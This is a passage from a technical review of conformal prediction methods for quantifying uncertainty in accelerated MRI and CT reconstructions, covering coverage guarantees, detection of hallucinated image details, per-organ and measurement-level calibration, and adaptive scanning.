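Separate calibration also takes a lot of data. Vovk suggests keeping a typical category above about 100 cases. For a condition that affects 2% of patients, that requires a calibration set of about 5,000, unless the hospital deliberately includes more patients with the condition. And the guarantee covers only the categories that someone has defined, so it could still fail for everyone with an unusual form of the condition.

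Angelopoulos and colleagues sorted pixels into four groups by interval width and checked the miss rate in each, but this check has the same limitation. A quarter of the pixels in a 320 by 320 image is 25,600, and the lesion's 400 pixels are 1.6% of those. The narrowest quarter could therefore have a miss rate of exactly 10% even if the intervals missed the entire lesion. The check also measures miss rates on test images rather than guaranteeing them. To guarantee a miss rate for each group, a developer would have to calibrate the groups separately, grouping pixels by their uncalibrated interval widths.

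### Overlapping groups and chosen shifts

Separate calibration requires each patient to belong to exactly one category, but a patient can be over 70, female and diabetic at once. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, allow groups to overlap. They start from the fact that exact conditional coverage is the same as requiring

E[f(y) × (covered − (1 − α))] = 0

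for every weighting f of the measurements, where "covered" is 1 if the interval contains the truth and 0 if it doesn't. They then ask for this only for a class of weightings that the developer chooses. A class containing only constant weightings gives marginal coverage. A weighting that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives coverage for that group. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes this kind of condition as a partial way around the impossibility results.

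A weighting can also describe a change in the mix of patients. If f is 3 for patients over 70 and 1 for everyone else, it represents a hospital where the ratio of patients over 70 to other patients is three times as high. The guarantee also holds at that hospital, provided the relationship between scans and true values is the same there.

Ordinary calibration uses one cut-off for all the errors. Gibbs and colleagues instead let the cut-off depend on the patient's features and fit it to the calibration errors with the quantile loss. When the features are group memberships, the cut-off is a sum of adjustments, one for each group the patient belongs to. At the minimum, no small change to a group's adjustment can reduce the loss, which means that about 10% of the errors in that group are above the cut-off. The fit also includes the new patient, with a trial value for the unknown error, so the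 new patient's error has the same chance of being above the cut-off as anyone else's in the group.

For every chosen group G, the resulting coverage is at least 1 − α and, if the errors have a continuous distribution, at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × P(G)).

With ten groups and 1,000 calibration cases, a group containing half the population has coverage between 90% and 92%. For a group containing 2%, the upper limit on coverage exceeds 100%, so its intervals could be much wider than necessary. Lowering that limit to 92% would take about 25,000 calibration cases.

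Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on microscope images of cells from different experiments, where a model had to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments each cell had received. Coverage with ordinary calibration varied widely between experiments and cell types, while their method did well on all of them. New images aren't labeled by experiment, so they trained a second model to estimate which experiment each image resembled. A similar model could estimate a scan's scanner type or anatomy, but the guarantee would then apply to the estimated features, not the true groups.

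In another test, on crime rates in US communities, they included a class of weightings too rich for an exact guarantee, but the method could still estimate how far coverage would be from its target. It predicted that coverage would be too low for communities with older populations and too high for those with high median incomes, and its estimates closely matched the observed coverage at the two points they checked.

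In simulations, the intervals grew longer as the researchers added features unrelated to the outcome. If there are more features than calibration cases and nothing restrains the fit, the method returns every possible value. On the crime data, the method's intervals were about as long as those of most alternatives, but *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found the method's prediction sets significantly larger than optimal in practice and attributed this partly to the stronger guarantee.

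### Covering the whole image at once

Unlike any of these remedies, joint coverage counts an image as covered only if every pixel is inside its interval.

Split conformal prediction can provide this with a different score. For each calibration image, the developer divides the error at each pixel by its estimated size u and keeps the largest ratio:

s = max over all pixels of |x − x̂|/u.

With 99 calibration images, the 90th smallest score sets the width of all the intervals. The next image then has a 90% chance of having no misses. If it has none, every spot in the image is covered, including any hallucinated ones, so it doesn't matter where the radiologist looks or why.

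But the intervals have to be much wider. If the errors at the 102,400 pixels were independent and followed a bell curve, each pixel's interval could miss only about one time in a million. It would have to extend about 4.9 standard deviations either way, three times as far as for ordinary 90% coverage. For one region of 20 by 20 pixels, chosen in advance, each interval would have to extend about 3.7 standard deviations. Real errors tend to occur together, which reduces the widening. But a single pixel where the model badly underestimates its error can determine the score of an entire image, and a few such images can widen the intervals for every patient.

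Joint coverage is still an average over patients. If the radiologist studies only the images that contain something striking, the selection problem arises again, this time for whole images. The 2% of patients with the rare condition could all be among the 10% whose images contain a miss, and the miss could be at the lesion.

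## Do the wide intervals fall on the fabricated details?

Coverage alone doesn't tell a radiologist where to look, because the permitted misses could all be false vessels and erased lesions. It is easy to run together three different claims about the intervals:

- They contain the true value as often as they should.
- They are wider where the model's error is larger.
- The widest ones pick out hallucinations.

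Calibration guarantees coverage, but it doesn't guarantee that the wide intervals fall on the fabricated details. Tests on MRI scans support fairly well the claim that intervals are wider where errors are larger, but there is much less evidence that they are wider where the model hallucinates. The 2022 paper on intervals for images and the QUTCC paper support the claim about hallucinations with marked examples, rather than by measuring the share of hallucinations that interval width would identify.

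### Widths and errors in MRI

Giannakopoulos, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, measured how closely interval widths follow the true error. They used 4,469 fastMRI brain scans for training, 689 for calibration and 558 for testing. For knee scans, the corresponding numbers were 973, 50 and 99.

For each acceleration, they trained a network that alternates between cleaning up the image and making it more consistent with the measurements. They then froze this network and trained two U-Nets on its output images. One predicts how far the interval should extend below the reconstructed brightness, and the other predicts how far above. A single factor λ scales both distances, as in the 2022 method. The paper gives its level as α = 90%, which presumably means 90% coverage, although its formulas use α for the permitted error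 rate.

| Scan | λ | Average width (% of maximum brightness) | Correlation of width with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, 2-fold | 1.31 | 2.1–3.4 | 0.82 |
| Brain, 4-fold | 1.54 | 3.4–5.3 | 0.91 |
| Brain, 6-fold | 1.59 | 4.0–6.1 | 0.92 |
| Brain, 8-fold | 1.74 | 4.8–7.3 | 0.91 |
| Brain, 10-fold | 1.87 | 5.4–8.3 | 0.90 |
| Knee, 4-fold | 1.42 | 4.6 | 0.80 |
| Knee, 6-fold | 1.68 | 6.3 | 0.82 |

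The ranges cover five types of brain image. Every λ is above 1, so the uncalibrated intervals were always too narrow, and more so at higher acceleration. The calibration was stable with fewer scans. At sixfold acceleration, λ was 1.59 with all the calibration scans, 1.63 with half and 1.58 with a quarter. Coverage is less certain for the knees because fifty scans are fewer than the 116 independent cases that the simple Hoeffding bound requires to certify a 10% miss rate. The guarantee may therefore depend on counting slices of one knee as separate cases.

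A correlation of 1 would mean that width and error rise together along a straight line, and 0 would mean they have no linear relation. At fourfold acceleration, the older method, which predicts the error size directly, reached correlations of only 0.69 for brains and 0.24 for knees. The poor knee result is more likely due to the smaller training set than to the small calibration set, which Giannakopoulos and colleagues blame. Calibration multiplies all widths by the same number, which can't change a correlation.

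The high correlations also depend on blurring. Before comparing the two maps, the researchers smoothed both with a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. Without this smoothing, the brain correlation fell from about 0.9 to 0.39, a drop they attribute to pixel-level noise in the error map.

Even ideal widths would correlate only modestly with the errors at single pixels. Suppose every error follows a bell curve and every width is exactly proportional to that curve's standard deviation. If the widths vary across the image by half their average, their correlation with the size of the actual errors is only about 0.51, because a pixel with a wide interval can still have a small error by luck. Blurring removes much of this randomness but keeps larger structures, so a false vessel 3 pixels wide keeps about 55% of its height. The blurred correlation is therefore the fairer test for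 a patch of tissue, but a radiologist shouldn't read much into the width at one pixel.

### A bright lesion that no patient had

A high correlation doesn't show that the widths expose hallucinations. As with SSIM, the problem is that a false vessel covers very few pixels, so the intervals could be narrow there with almost no effect on the correlation.

Encouragingly, in some of the example images, the intervals were wider at a brain lesion and around an artefact left by earlier surgery when acceleration was fourfold or higher. But the lesion was real, so a wide interval there indicates that the model tends to reconstruct such tissue poorly, not that it invented something. The intervals at a torn meniscus in one knee stayed narrow, according to the researchers because the tear looked simple and the training scans contained enough similar tears.

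The paper comes closest to testing a hallucination with an artificial bright lesion inserted into brain images at sixfold acceleration. The training data contained nothing like the lesion, and the intervals widened markedly around it. The paper presents this as an example and does not report a detection rate.

The design of the U-Nets may explain part of the increase. Each one outputs a fraction between 0 and 1, which the method multiplies by the reconstructed brightness. A spot twice as bright gets an interval twice as wide if the U-Nets' outputs stay the same. A hand-drawn lesion is also easier to recognise as unusual than a hallucination, which tends to resemble the training images.

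The same design is a problem for erased details. With λ = 1.54, the upper end of an interval can be at most 2.54 times the reconstructed brightness. If a vessel has a true brightness of 0.80 and the model shows tissue at 0.30, the interval can't extend above 0.76, so it excludes the true brightness.

Giannakopoulos and colleagues warn that the uncertainty estimates will be unreliable if the reconstruction network is confidently wrong. The U-Nets receive only the reconstructed image, so if a cyst barely changes the measurements, as in the detail-transfer theorems, both the reconstruction and the intervals are nearly the same with or without the cyst.

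### Brains of the wrong size

In *How Should We Evaluate Uncertainty in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction?*, Trautmann, Wijeratne and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in the shape of the anatomy rather than in individual pixels. The February 2025 version describes tests on 20 brain scans of presumably healthy people. The researchers trained ensembles of five to ten networks for each of five designs. They then warped the reconstructions to match the reference scan and recorded how much each small region had to grow or shrink.

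The worst design distorted large structures by up to about 6%. The best design's distortions were more localized and reached about 3%. The pixelwise standard deviation of the ensemble did not show this structural bias. When the researchers measured the volumes of brain structures with segmentation software, the two designs with the highest SSIM had less variation between networks but more bias in the volumes.

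Pixel intervals can miss an error in a structure's volume because the error changes each pixel so little. If a round structure 20 mm across loses 3% of its volume, its radius shrinks by about 1%, or 0.1 mm. In a scan with 1 mm pixels, each pixel on the boundary changes by roughly a tenth of the contrast between the structure and its surroundings. Ordinary intervals could easily contain a change that small, so every pixel's true value could fall inside its interval while the structure is the wrong size. That matters in Alzheimer's trials, which often use brain volumes to judge whether a treatment works.

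These ensembles were uncalibrated, so the study didn't test guaranteed intervals. Still, calibrating them with a single λ wouldn't have moved the spread to the distorted regions. Quantile regression might do better, because it learns from actual errors and can widen the intervals where all the networks make the same mistake, if that mistake also occurs in training. The segmentation software adds further doubt, since its faster mode noticeably changed the estimated volume of the cerebellum.

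### Where the widest intervals fell

*CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison. Its Conformal Hallucination Estimation Metric, or CHEM, represents an image as a sum of wavelets or shearlets, which are small wave-like patterns with different positions, sizes and directions. It calibrates an interval for the strength of each pattern, with 99% coverage in the experiments. The score is how far the true strength falls outside the interval, up to a fixed cap. Computing it requires ground truth, so developers can use it to compare models, but a radiologist can't use it on a new patient.

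The patterns make structured errors easier to detect. If a false detail of total size h consists of s patterns, at least one of them has a strength of h/√s or more. A detail of size 1 made of 4 patterns must therefore have one of at least 0.5, while an error of the same size spread over 100 patterns may have none above 0.1. If the interval extends 0.2 either way, only the 4-pattern detail is sure to stand out, ignoring noise. CHEM found fewer hallucinations in a small network called Learnlets than in a U-Net with similar average error.

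Li and colleagues compared CHEM with the widths of calibrated pixel intervals and with the null-space hallucination map that Bhadra and colleagues proposed. They used two tasks, sharpening images of galaxies and enlarging photographs fourfold. For each map, they calculated the share of the image over which its values effectively spread, where 100% means a perfectly even spread.

| Map | Galaxy image | Photograph |
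|---|---|---|
| Interval width | 98% | 85% |
| Actual error | 43% | 20% |
| Null-space hallucination map | 47% | 16% |
| CHEM | 1.5–2.7% | 5.7–7.9% |

The percentages come from one image per task, but tests on 200 more images per task showed the same pattern. The intervals had nearly the same width everywhere, even though the size of the errors varied.

The researchers also checked whether the widest 1% of intervals fell on the 1% of pixels with the highest CHEM scores. Depending on the type of wavelet, about 11% to 23% of the widest intervals fell on those pixels in the galaxy image and 8% to 18% in the photograph, compared with the 1% expected by chance. (These percentages are converted from the paper's overlap measure.) The widths therefore contain some information about hallucinations, but at least three quarters of the widest intervals fell elsewhere.

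This comparison may underrate the safeguard. Li and colleagues predicted the error size directly, a method that did much worse than quantile regression in the MRI study. CHEM is also high where an interval fails to contain the truth and zero where the interval is wide enough to contain it, so it doesn't mark confirmed hallucinations. The paper gives no detection rate against labelled hallucinations.

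### Checking an image against the raw data

Some hallucinations contradict the measurement, so it is possible to catch them without ground truth. Gätzner and Kirschner (2026), in *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography*, do this for CT, which sends X-rays through an object from many angles. For any candidate image x, physics gives the expected number of photons at each detector, and the actual counts vary randomly around it in a known way. Let L(x) be minus the logarithm of the probability of all the recorded counts if x were the true image. A low L(x) means a good fit. The confidence set contains every image with

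L(x) ≤ β + log(1/δ).

To calculate β, the method reconstructs an image from the angles recorded so far and uses it to predict the counts at the next angle. It then sums the negative log probabilities of the actual counts under these predictions. Better predictions give a lower β and a smaller set.

The proof compares the predictions with the true image x*. The ratio

e^(L(x*) − β)

is the probability of the data under the predictions divided by their probability under the true image. Its expected value remains 1 however many angles the scanner adds. Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, then limits the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that it ever reaches 20, which it would have to do for the true image to fall outside the set. The method needs no calibration cases, and the guarantee holds for each object rather than on average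 over patients. But it does depend on the forward model and the noise model being right.

Gätzner and Kirschner generated reconstructions with diffusion models and flagged any that fell outside the set. The flagged images had clearly lower PSNR, but because they define a hallucination as an image outside the set, the test can't measure what share of false details the method would catch. The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses, and they note that an image inside the set may still contain artefacts. In a separate test with images known to be wrong, the tightest sets at high X-ray intensity usually excluded the true image when it was rotated by just 1 degree.

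The hallucination test used simulated scans from 200 angles, so the data determined the image apart from noise. False details are harder to detect in accelerated MRI, because one that comes from the null space leaves L(x) unchanged. The flag also applies to the whole image, so it doesn't show which part is wrong.

### Checking an image patch by patch

In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration present a test for developers who have a full scan for comparison (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The test divides the reconstruction and the reference scan into small patches and measures how well each pair correlates at successively finer levels of detail. The correlation normally drops at the finest levels, where noise dominates. The test flags a patch if the correlation drops at an unusually coarse level. For CT, the researchers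 set the cut-off from hallucinations they had annotated in five images, after consulting a medical officer.

Two networks that enlarge CT images fourfold were tested on 12,032 patches from one patient. The method flagged 3.7% of patches from the first network when the images resembled its training data and 6.5% when they had a sharper texture. The second network had better structural similarity (SSIM), but the method flagged more of its patches, 4.2% and 7.5% respectively. The researchers say the additional flags could reflect more hallucinations or more false alarms.

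In MRI with threefold acceleration, the method flagged 43 of 196 patches (22%) from a U-Net, compared with 60 from direct conversion of the same data and 2 from the full data. The high count for direct conversion suggests that the method also responds to ordinary aliasing. The researchers and a medical officer reviewed the flagged MRI patches and found anomalies in the overwhelming majority, so most flags seem to have been right, but the researchers also show clear errors that the method missed. The patch counts don't measure what share of the hallucinations it caught. In CT, the method missed several hallucinations in one slice but flagged them in a neighbouring one.

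### Made-up hallucinations with known locations

Researchers need reliably labeled hallucinations to measure a detection rate, but experts disagree on the labels. When two experts marked hallucinated patches in 50 images for *HalluGen*, their agreement was only 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The project therefore made its own, starting with 1,450 brain images degraded to resemble scans from a cheaper, weaker MRI scanner. A diffusion model made three reconstructions of each image: one without inserted errors, one with intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the measurement, and one with extrinsic hallucinations, which are errors that do not contradict it. This produced 4,350 images, with the location of every inserted error known. Two experts who tried to tell the altered images from ordinary reconstructions were right 50.5% of the time, about as often as if they had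 guessed.

A neural network then learned to detect the hallucinations from the reconstruction and the measurement. Once trained, it doesn't need ground truth. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random hallucinated image higher than a random clean one, was 0.91 for intrinsic hallucinations and 0.77 for extrinsic ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing. To detect extrinsic hallucinations, the network probably uses learned anatomy or subtle traces of the way the project made them. On hand-labeled real outputs from other models, the AUC was 0.73, though the experts' low agreement suggests that those labels are uncertain.

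*HalluGen* also introduces a score called SHAFE, which compares a reconstruction with the true image and gives the most weight to the worst patches. Even with the true image to compare against, one version missed 32% of hallucinated images and wrongly flagged 14% of clean ones.

These labelled images could help answer much of the question about intervals. Researchers could calibrate a model, rank the patches by interval width, and count how many of the inserted errors fall in the patches with the widest intervals. *HalluGen* tests image-quality scores and its own detector but doesn't test intervals.

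### Why width is an imperfect alarm

Sharp edges have wide intervals whether they are real or fabricated. If a vessel with brightness 0.80 lies in tissue with brightness 0.30, shifting its edge by half a pixel changes the brightness there by 0.25. The model can rarely place an edge to within half a pixel, so the intervals have to be wide around most sharp boundaries. A thin vessel is almost all edge, so a real one has intervals about as wide as a fabricated one.

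Quantile regression can also give a narrow interval at a hallucination, as an ensemble can when all its members make the same mistake. A 90% interval can leave out a rare alternative, as it did with the bright pixel that appeared in one object in 25. If 3% of the bright lines that look like a particular vessel are false, the interval can stay close to the brightness of a real vessel, without any sign that the vessel may not exist.

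Finally, the interval is about brightness, not about whether an object exists. Take two structures in tissue with a brightness of 0.30:

| Structure | Reconstructed brightness | Interval | Width | Could it be ordinary tissue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright vessel | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.95 | 0.35 | No, if the interval is right |
| Faint lesion | 0.34 | 0.29 to 0.39 | 0.10 | Yes |

An uncertainty map would highlight the vessel and leave the lesion dark, even though the lesion may not be there. Checking whether the interval includes the brightness of the surrounding tissue would work better than looking at the interval's width. But this test checks one pixel at a time, and a lesion covers many pixels that are likely to be wrong together.

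### How many flags would be right?

A fairly sensitive alarm can still be wrong most of the time if hallucinations are rare. Imagine that 1% of patches contain a hallucination, that software flags the 10% of patches with the widest intervals, and that this catches 80% of the hallucinations. These numbers are only an illustration. Out of 10,000 patches:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
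| Hallucinated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 920 | 8,980 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,000 flags (8%) are correct. A flagged patch is still eight times as likely as an average one to contain a hallucination, and the risk in an unflagged patch is about 0.2%, compared with 1% on average. But if each image were divided into 49 patches, as in the FDA researchers' MRI test, a radiologist would see about five flags per image and one correct flag for every two or three images.

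For half the flags to be correct, the software would have to catch the same 80 hallucinations with only 160 flags, which means wrongly flagging just 0.8% of sound patches instead of 9.3%. SHAFE's error rates, which apply to whole images, are also too high. If 1% of images contained a hallucination, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct.

Hallucinations may well be rarer than this at the two- to fourfold acceleration common in hospitals. If only 0.1% of patches contained a hallucination, and the software still flagged 10% of patches and caught 80% of hallucinations, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Radiologists might reasonably stop checking the flags.

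## Can the guarantee cover what the user needs to know?

Doctors need to know whether cartilage is torn, how large an organ is, or whether an image is good enough to use, and rarely the brightness of a pixel. Calibration can produce an interval for any number that a developer can compute from a true image, because the calibration cases include true images. Researchers have done this for regions, measurements, diagnoses and overall image quality, and some have used the results to decide when to continue a scan or withhold an image. The main drawback is that someone has to choose which number to calibrate in advance.

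### Hiding the unreliable parts

*What's Behind the Mask* (Kutiel, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) replaces the intervals with a mask that gives each pixel a number m between 0 and 1. A pixel with m = 1 stays as it is, and one with m = 0 turns black. The user sees the reconstruction with its unreliable parts dimmed or hidden.

A second network computes the mask from the model's input and output. Its training minimises

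‖m − 1‖² + μ × d(m·x, m·x̂),

where d is the distance between the masked true image and the masked reconstruction. The first term penalises hiding pixels, the second penalises errors that remain visible, and μ sets the balance between them. The distance doesn't have to compare images pixel by pixel. It can also compare textures and shapes, which pixel intervals can't do.

The developer then calibrates the strength of the mask. They choose a limit for the distance and find, for each calibration image, the lightest masking that meets it. They use a strength that is enough for 90% of those images. For example, suppose three pixels have errors of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50, and the limit on the total error is 0.15. Leaving the first two pixels alone and multiplying the third by 0.2 gives 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.15.

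Kutiel and colleagues tested this on photographs and on microscope images of rat cells, with 1,000 calibration images for each task. Fewer than 10% of the test images exceeded the limit, as intended.

But the guarantee covers only the total error, so it doesn't require the mask to hide the right pixels. Multiplying every pixel by 0.5 would halve the total error without identifying any mistakes, and only the training discourages this. As with SSIM, a small hallucination adds little to the total, so an image could meet the limit with a false vessel still visible.

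### Calibrating each organ

Another approach keeps the pixel intervals but uses several factors λ per image instead of one. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes an earlier method by Teneggi and others, K-RCPS, which sorts the pixels into K groups and gives each group its own factor. It chooses the factors to keep the average interval short while controlling the error rate. Background pixels then don't get wider intervals just because the edges of organs need them.

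In CT scans, the natural groups are organs. Teneggi, Stayman and Sulam (2025), in *Conformal Risk Control for Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Computed Tomography*, use software to outline the organs in each reconstruction, so the groups follow the patient's anatomy. They offer two kinds of calibration:

- **Whole image:** each organ has its own factor, but the guarantee limits only the miss rate for the entire image.
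- **Per organ:** the developer calibrates each organ independently, so the guarantee limits the miss rate in the liver, for example, as well as in the kidneys.

The whole-image version gives the shortest intervals. In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Teneggi and colleagues recommend the per-organ version for planning tumour surgery or assessing an organ for transplant, where an error in one organ matters most. They suggest the whole-image version for tasks such as measuring total lesion volume.

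The results include a map that shows each organ in grey, with brighter shades for organs that needed a larger correction. One reviewer didn't know how to interpret the shades or what a good map would look like. The reviewer accepted the paper after the authors explained its practical use, but a busy doctor might have the same difficulty.

An organ is still much larger than most lesions, so the misses the guarantee allows in the liver could include a whole lesion. The software also outlines the reconstruction rather than the true image, so the guarantee for the liver applies to whatever the software labels as liver.

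### Errors that occur together

Pixel intervals don't show that neighbouring pixels are often wrong together. In the earlier two-pixel example, (5, 5) and (2, 8) both fitted the measurement, so the intervals ran from 2 to 5 and from 5 to 8. These intervals also allow (2, 5) and (5, 8), whose averages are 3.5 and 6.5, although the scanner recorded an average of 5.

Belhasin, Romano and colleagues (2023) avoid such impossible combinations in *Principal Uncertainty Quantification with Spatial Correlation for Image Restoration Problems*. They draw many reconstructions from a diffusion model, find the directions in which these differ most (the principal components), and build an interval along each direction. In the example, the reconstructions differ only in the direction (−3, 3). The interval along it runs from (5, 5) to (2, 8), and the interval at right angles to it has zero width. As a user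 moves from (5, 5) to (2, 8), the first pixel dims and the second brightens. In a scan, moving along a single direction might make a whole vessel appear or disappear.

Each image has a coordinate along every direction, just as it has a brightness at every pixel. Calibration scales the intervals until they contain a chosen share of the true image's coordinates, averaged over images. A full image has too many directions to inspect, so a user may choose to keep only the few that account for most of the variation. Calibration then also limits how much of the true image those directions fail to reproduce.

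On colour patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the regions were about 10 times smaller than with pixel intervals when the task was sharpening photographs or filling gaps in them, and about 100 times smaller when it was adding colour. But Belhasin and colleagues measure size by the geometric mean of the interval lengths, which a few very short intervals can make tiny. In the two-pixel example it would be √(4.24 × 0) = 0, even though nobody knows whether the second pixel is bright. A region 10 times smaller therefore doesn't mean 10 times less doubt about a particular detail. The directions also come from the model's samples, so if no sample contains a cyst, the few directions the user sees are unlikely to show one.

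### Measuring fat from an incomplete CT scan

A single measurement, such as a volume or a radiation dose, is easier to interpret than a region. *Metric-Guided Conformal Bounds for Probabilistic Image Reconstruction* (Cheung, Netherton and colleagues, 2025) calibrates such measurements directly. In their main example, a diffusion model reconstructs slices of the chest from only 15 X-ray projections, and the doctor wants to know how much fat each slice contains.

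The method works as follows:

1. For each of 596 calibration slices, the model produces 100 different reconstructions, and software measures the fat volume in each.
2. The 5% and 95% quantiles of the 100 volumes form a first interval.
3. The developer scores each end separately, as in conformalized quantile regression, by how far the fat volume in the true slice lies beyond it.
4. For each end, the developer takes the 568th smallest of the 596 scores and moves that end outwards by this amount.

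Suppose the first interval for a new slice is 40 to 46 ml, and the corrections are 1 ml at the lower end and 2 ml at the upper. The doctor then sees a range of 39 to 48 ml. The true volume falls below the range at most about 5% of the time and above it at most about 5%, so coverage is at least about 90%.

Cheung and colleagues compared this with the uncalibrated interval from step 2 and with calibrated pixel intervals. They also tested measurements for planning radiotherapy after breast removal, using 30 scans for calibration and 10 for testing. The table shows coverage for some of these measurements, where the target was 90%.

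| Measurement | Calibrated measurement | Uncalibrated measurement | Calibrated pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat in a slice | 90.2% | 80.4% | 31.6% |
| Maximum dose to the heart | 93.2% | 57.6% | 65.0% |
| Heart volume | 93.5% | 44.1% | 22.5% |
| Right lung volume | 93.0% | 17.6% | 0.0% |

Good pixel intervals don't automatically give good intervals for measurements. For fat volume, the ranges computed from calibrated pixel intervals were about three times as wide as those from calibrating the measurement itself, yet they contained the true volume less than a third of the time. A likely reason is that fat is defined as any pixel between −150 and −50 on the CT brightness scale. If a pixel's interval runs from −170 to −30, neither end counts as fat, although most of the values in between do. Counting fat pixels in one image made of the lower ends and another made of the upper ends can therefore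 give two volumes that are both too low.

Coverage in the radiotherapy tests was above 90% because the calibration set was small. With 30 scans, the correction at each end has to be the largest of the 30 scores. At each end, a new patient's score exceeds that correction about once in 31 times, so both ends hold for about 29 patients in 31, or 93.5%. The fat test had more data, but it used three slices per person and split the data by slice, so some people contributed to both calibration and testing.

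The doctor can also look at the reconstructions whose measurements are closest to the two ends of the range. For fat measurements, these show which parts of the chest account for the uncertainty. Cheung and colleagues give a radiotherapy example in which the heart dose should stay below 45 Gy (gray, the unit of absorbed radiation). If the range extends above that, the hospital can review the case before treatment.

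### Would the full scan show a tear?

The same approach works for the output of a diagnostic model. *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2024) used a neural network that scores a knee MRI from 0 to 1 for a torn meniscus. A patient with an accelerated scan has no full scan, so the interval has to contain the score the network would have given the full scan.

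Wen and colleagues generated 32 reconstructions of each accelerated scan and ran the network on each one to get 32 scores. The missing data could change the diagnosis if the scores range from 0.2 to 0.9, but probably not if they range from 0.88 to 0.91. Calibration corrects the range using other knees that have full scans.

This can show whether the reconstructions disagree about the diagnosis, which a pixel map can't. Two sets of reconstructions could vary by the same amount at every pixel, so their uncertainty maps would look alike. In one set, some images might clearly show a tear while others clearly show an intact meniscus. In the other, every image might show the same tear with different noise, which would leave the diagnosis unchanged.

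The researchers tested the intervals on 2,188 images from 100 knees, repeatedly and randomly splitting the images into calibration and test sets. Average coverage was very close to the 95% target. Intervals that adapted to each image were consistently shorter on average than intervals of fixed width.

### Several diagnoses at once

A radiologist usually checks a knee for more than one problem. If intervals for five conditions each had 90% coverage and their errors were independent, all five would contain the true values for only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of patients. Raising the coverage of each interval to 97.9% would bring that figure to 90%. But in practice errors often occur together, which makes these intervals wider than necessary.

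Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems*, calibrate the conditions together. They use a separate tuning set to convert each of a patient's five error scores into a percentile, and the highest percentile becomes the patient's overall score. If the five scores are at the 40th, 55th, 97th, 20th and 60th percentiles, the overall score is 97. Applying the usual rank argument to the overall scores gives a cut-off, such as 96, and each condition then gets intervals wide enough for 96% of the tuning cases. Using the largest raw error score instead would still guarantee joint coverage, but the condition with the largest typical errors would determine the width of every interval.

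The method is called minimax because, with unlimited data, it minimizes the highest coverage of any single condition while maintaining the required joint coverage. This prevents one condition from getting needlessly wide intervals. With eightfold acceleration and a target of 90%, the method's joint coverage was 90.0%, compared with 93.4% for the approach that treats the errors as unrelated. The benefit depends on having enough tuning data. At a target of 95%, one version gave a very wide interval for one condition, probably because it had only 656 tuning images.

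Joint coverage allows much narrower intervals here than for a whole image. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, each of the five intervals would have to extend about 2.3 standard deviations either way, compared with 4.9 for each of 102,400 pixels.

### How close is the image to the truth?

Sometimes the user has no specific measurement in mind and only wants to know whether the image is good. Scores such as SSIM require the true image, which is unavailable for a new patient. *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025) instead calibrates a lower bound on the score.

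The method starts with one reconstruction, the image that the doctor will see, and generates 32 other possible images of the same patient. It compares the reconstruction with each of the 32 as if that image were the truth, and takes the 5% quantile of the scores. If the 32 images came from the exact posterior, the true image would be like one more of them, and its score would fall below this quantile about 5% of the time. Real samplers are less reliable, so calibration shifts the quantile by a fixed amount. With a quantile of 0.84 and a shift of 0.03, for instance, the doctor would see a lower bound of 0.81 on SSIM, with 95% coverage.

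The researchers first tested this on noisy photographs of faces, using the diffusion sampler DDRM. In the earlier study of uncertainty regions, DDRM's 90% regions almost never contained the true image. After calibration, the bounds held for 95.0% of the test images with all four quality scores the researchers tried. The bounds were also stricter for good images than for bad ones, so a user could tell the two apart.

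This tells the user little about a particular false detail. The false vessel in the first section would lower SSIM by only about 0.002, so an image could contain it and still have a high, valid bound. Other scores may be closer to what doctors care about. Wen and colleagues cite a clinical study of 35 quality scores in which DISTS, which compares structure and texture, agreed best with radiologists' ratings of noise, contrast and artefacts. But ratings of visible artefacts are also a poor test for a hallucination that looks real.

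### Scanning until the interval is narrow

A doctor who sees a wide interval can request more data, and a scanner could do this automatically. Wen and colleagues (2024) simulated a knee scan that starts at sixteenfold acceleration and continues to eightfold, fourfold, twofold and finally a full scan. The scan stops once the 99% interval for the tear score is narrower than 0.1. They tested this procedure on eight knees and used 92 others for calibration.

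| Type of interval | Average acceleration | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | 2.0 | 99.1% |
| Width scaled by the spread of the scores | 5.2 | 99.2% |
| Quantiles of the scores | 6.8 | 98.7% |

The fixed-width interval became narrow enough only at twofold acceleration, so every patient needed half of a full scan. With the quantile intervals, the average slice needed about 15% of the data. With the scaled intervals, some difficult slices needed a full scan, which is reasonable if the faster scans left the diagnosis unclear.

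In *CUTE-MRI*, Fischer, Morshuis and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to the volume of cartilage behind the kneecap and to the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's left ventricle that it pumps out with each beat. The system makes 20 reconstructions after each step, outlines the cartilage or the ventricle in each, and calculates the measurement and its calibrated interval. The simulated scans start at high acceleration, up to 32-fold, and stop when the interval is narrower than 0.5 cm³ for cartilage or 15% for the ejection fraction. Fischer and colleagues report shorter scans than with fixed protocols.

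### Does repeated checking preserve the guarantee?

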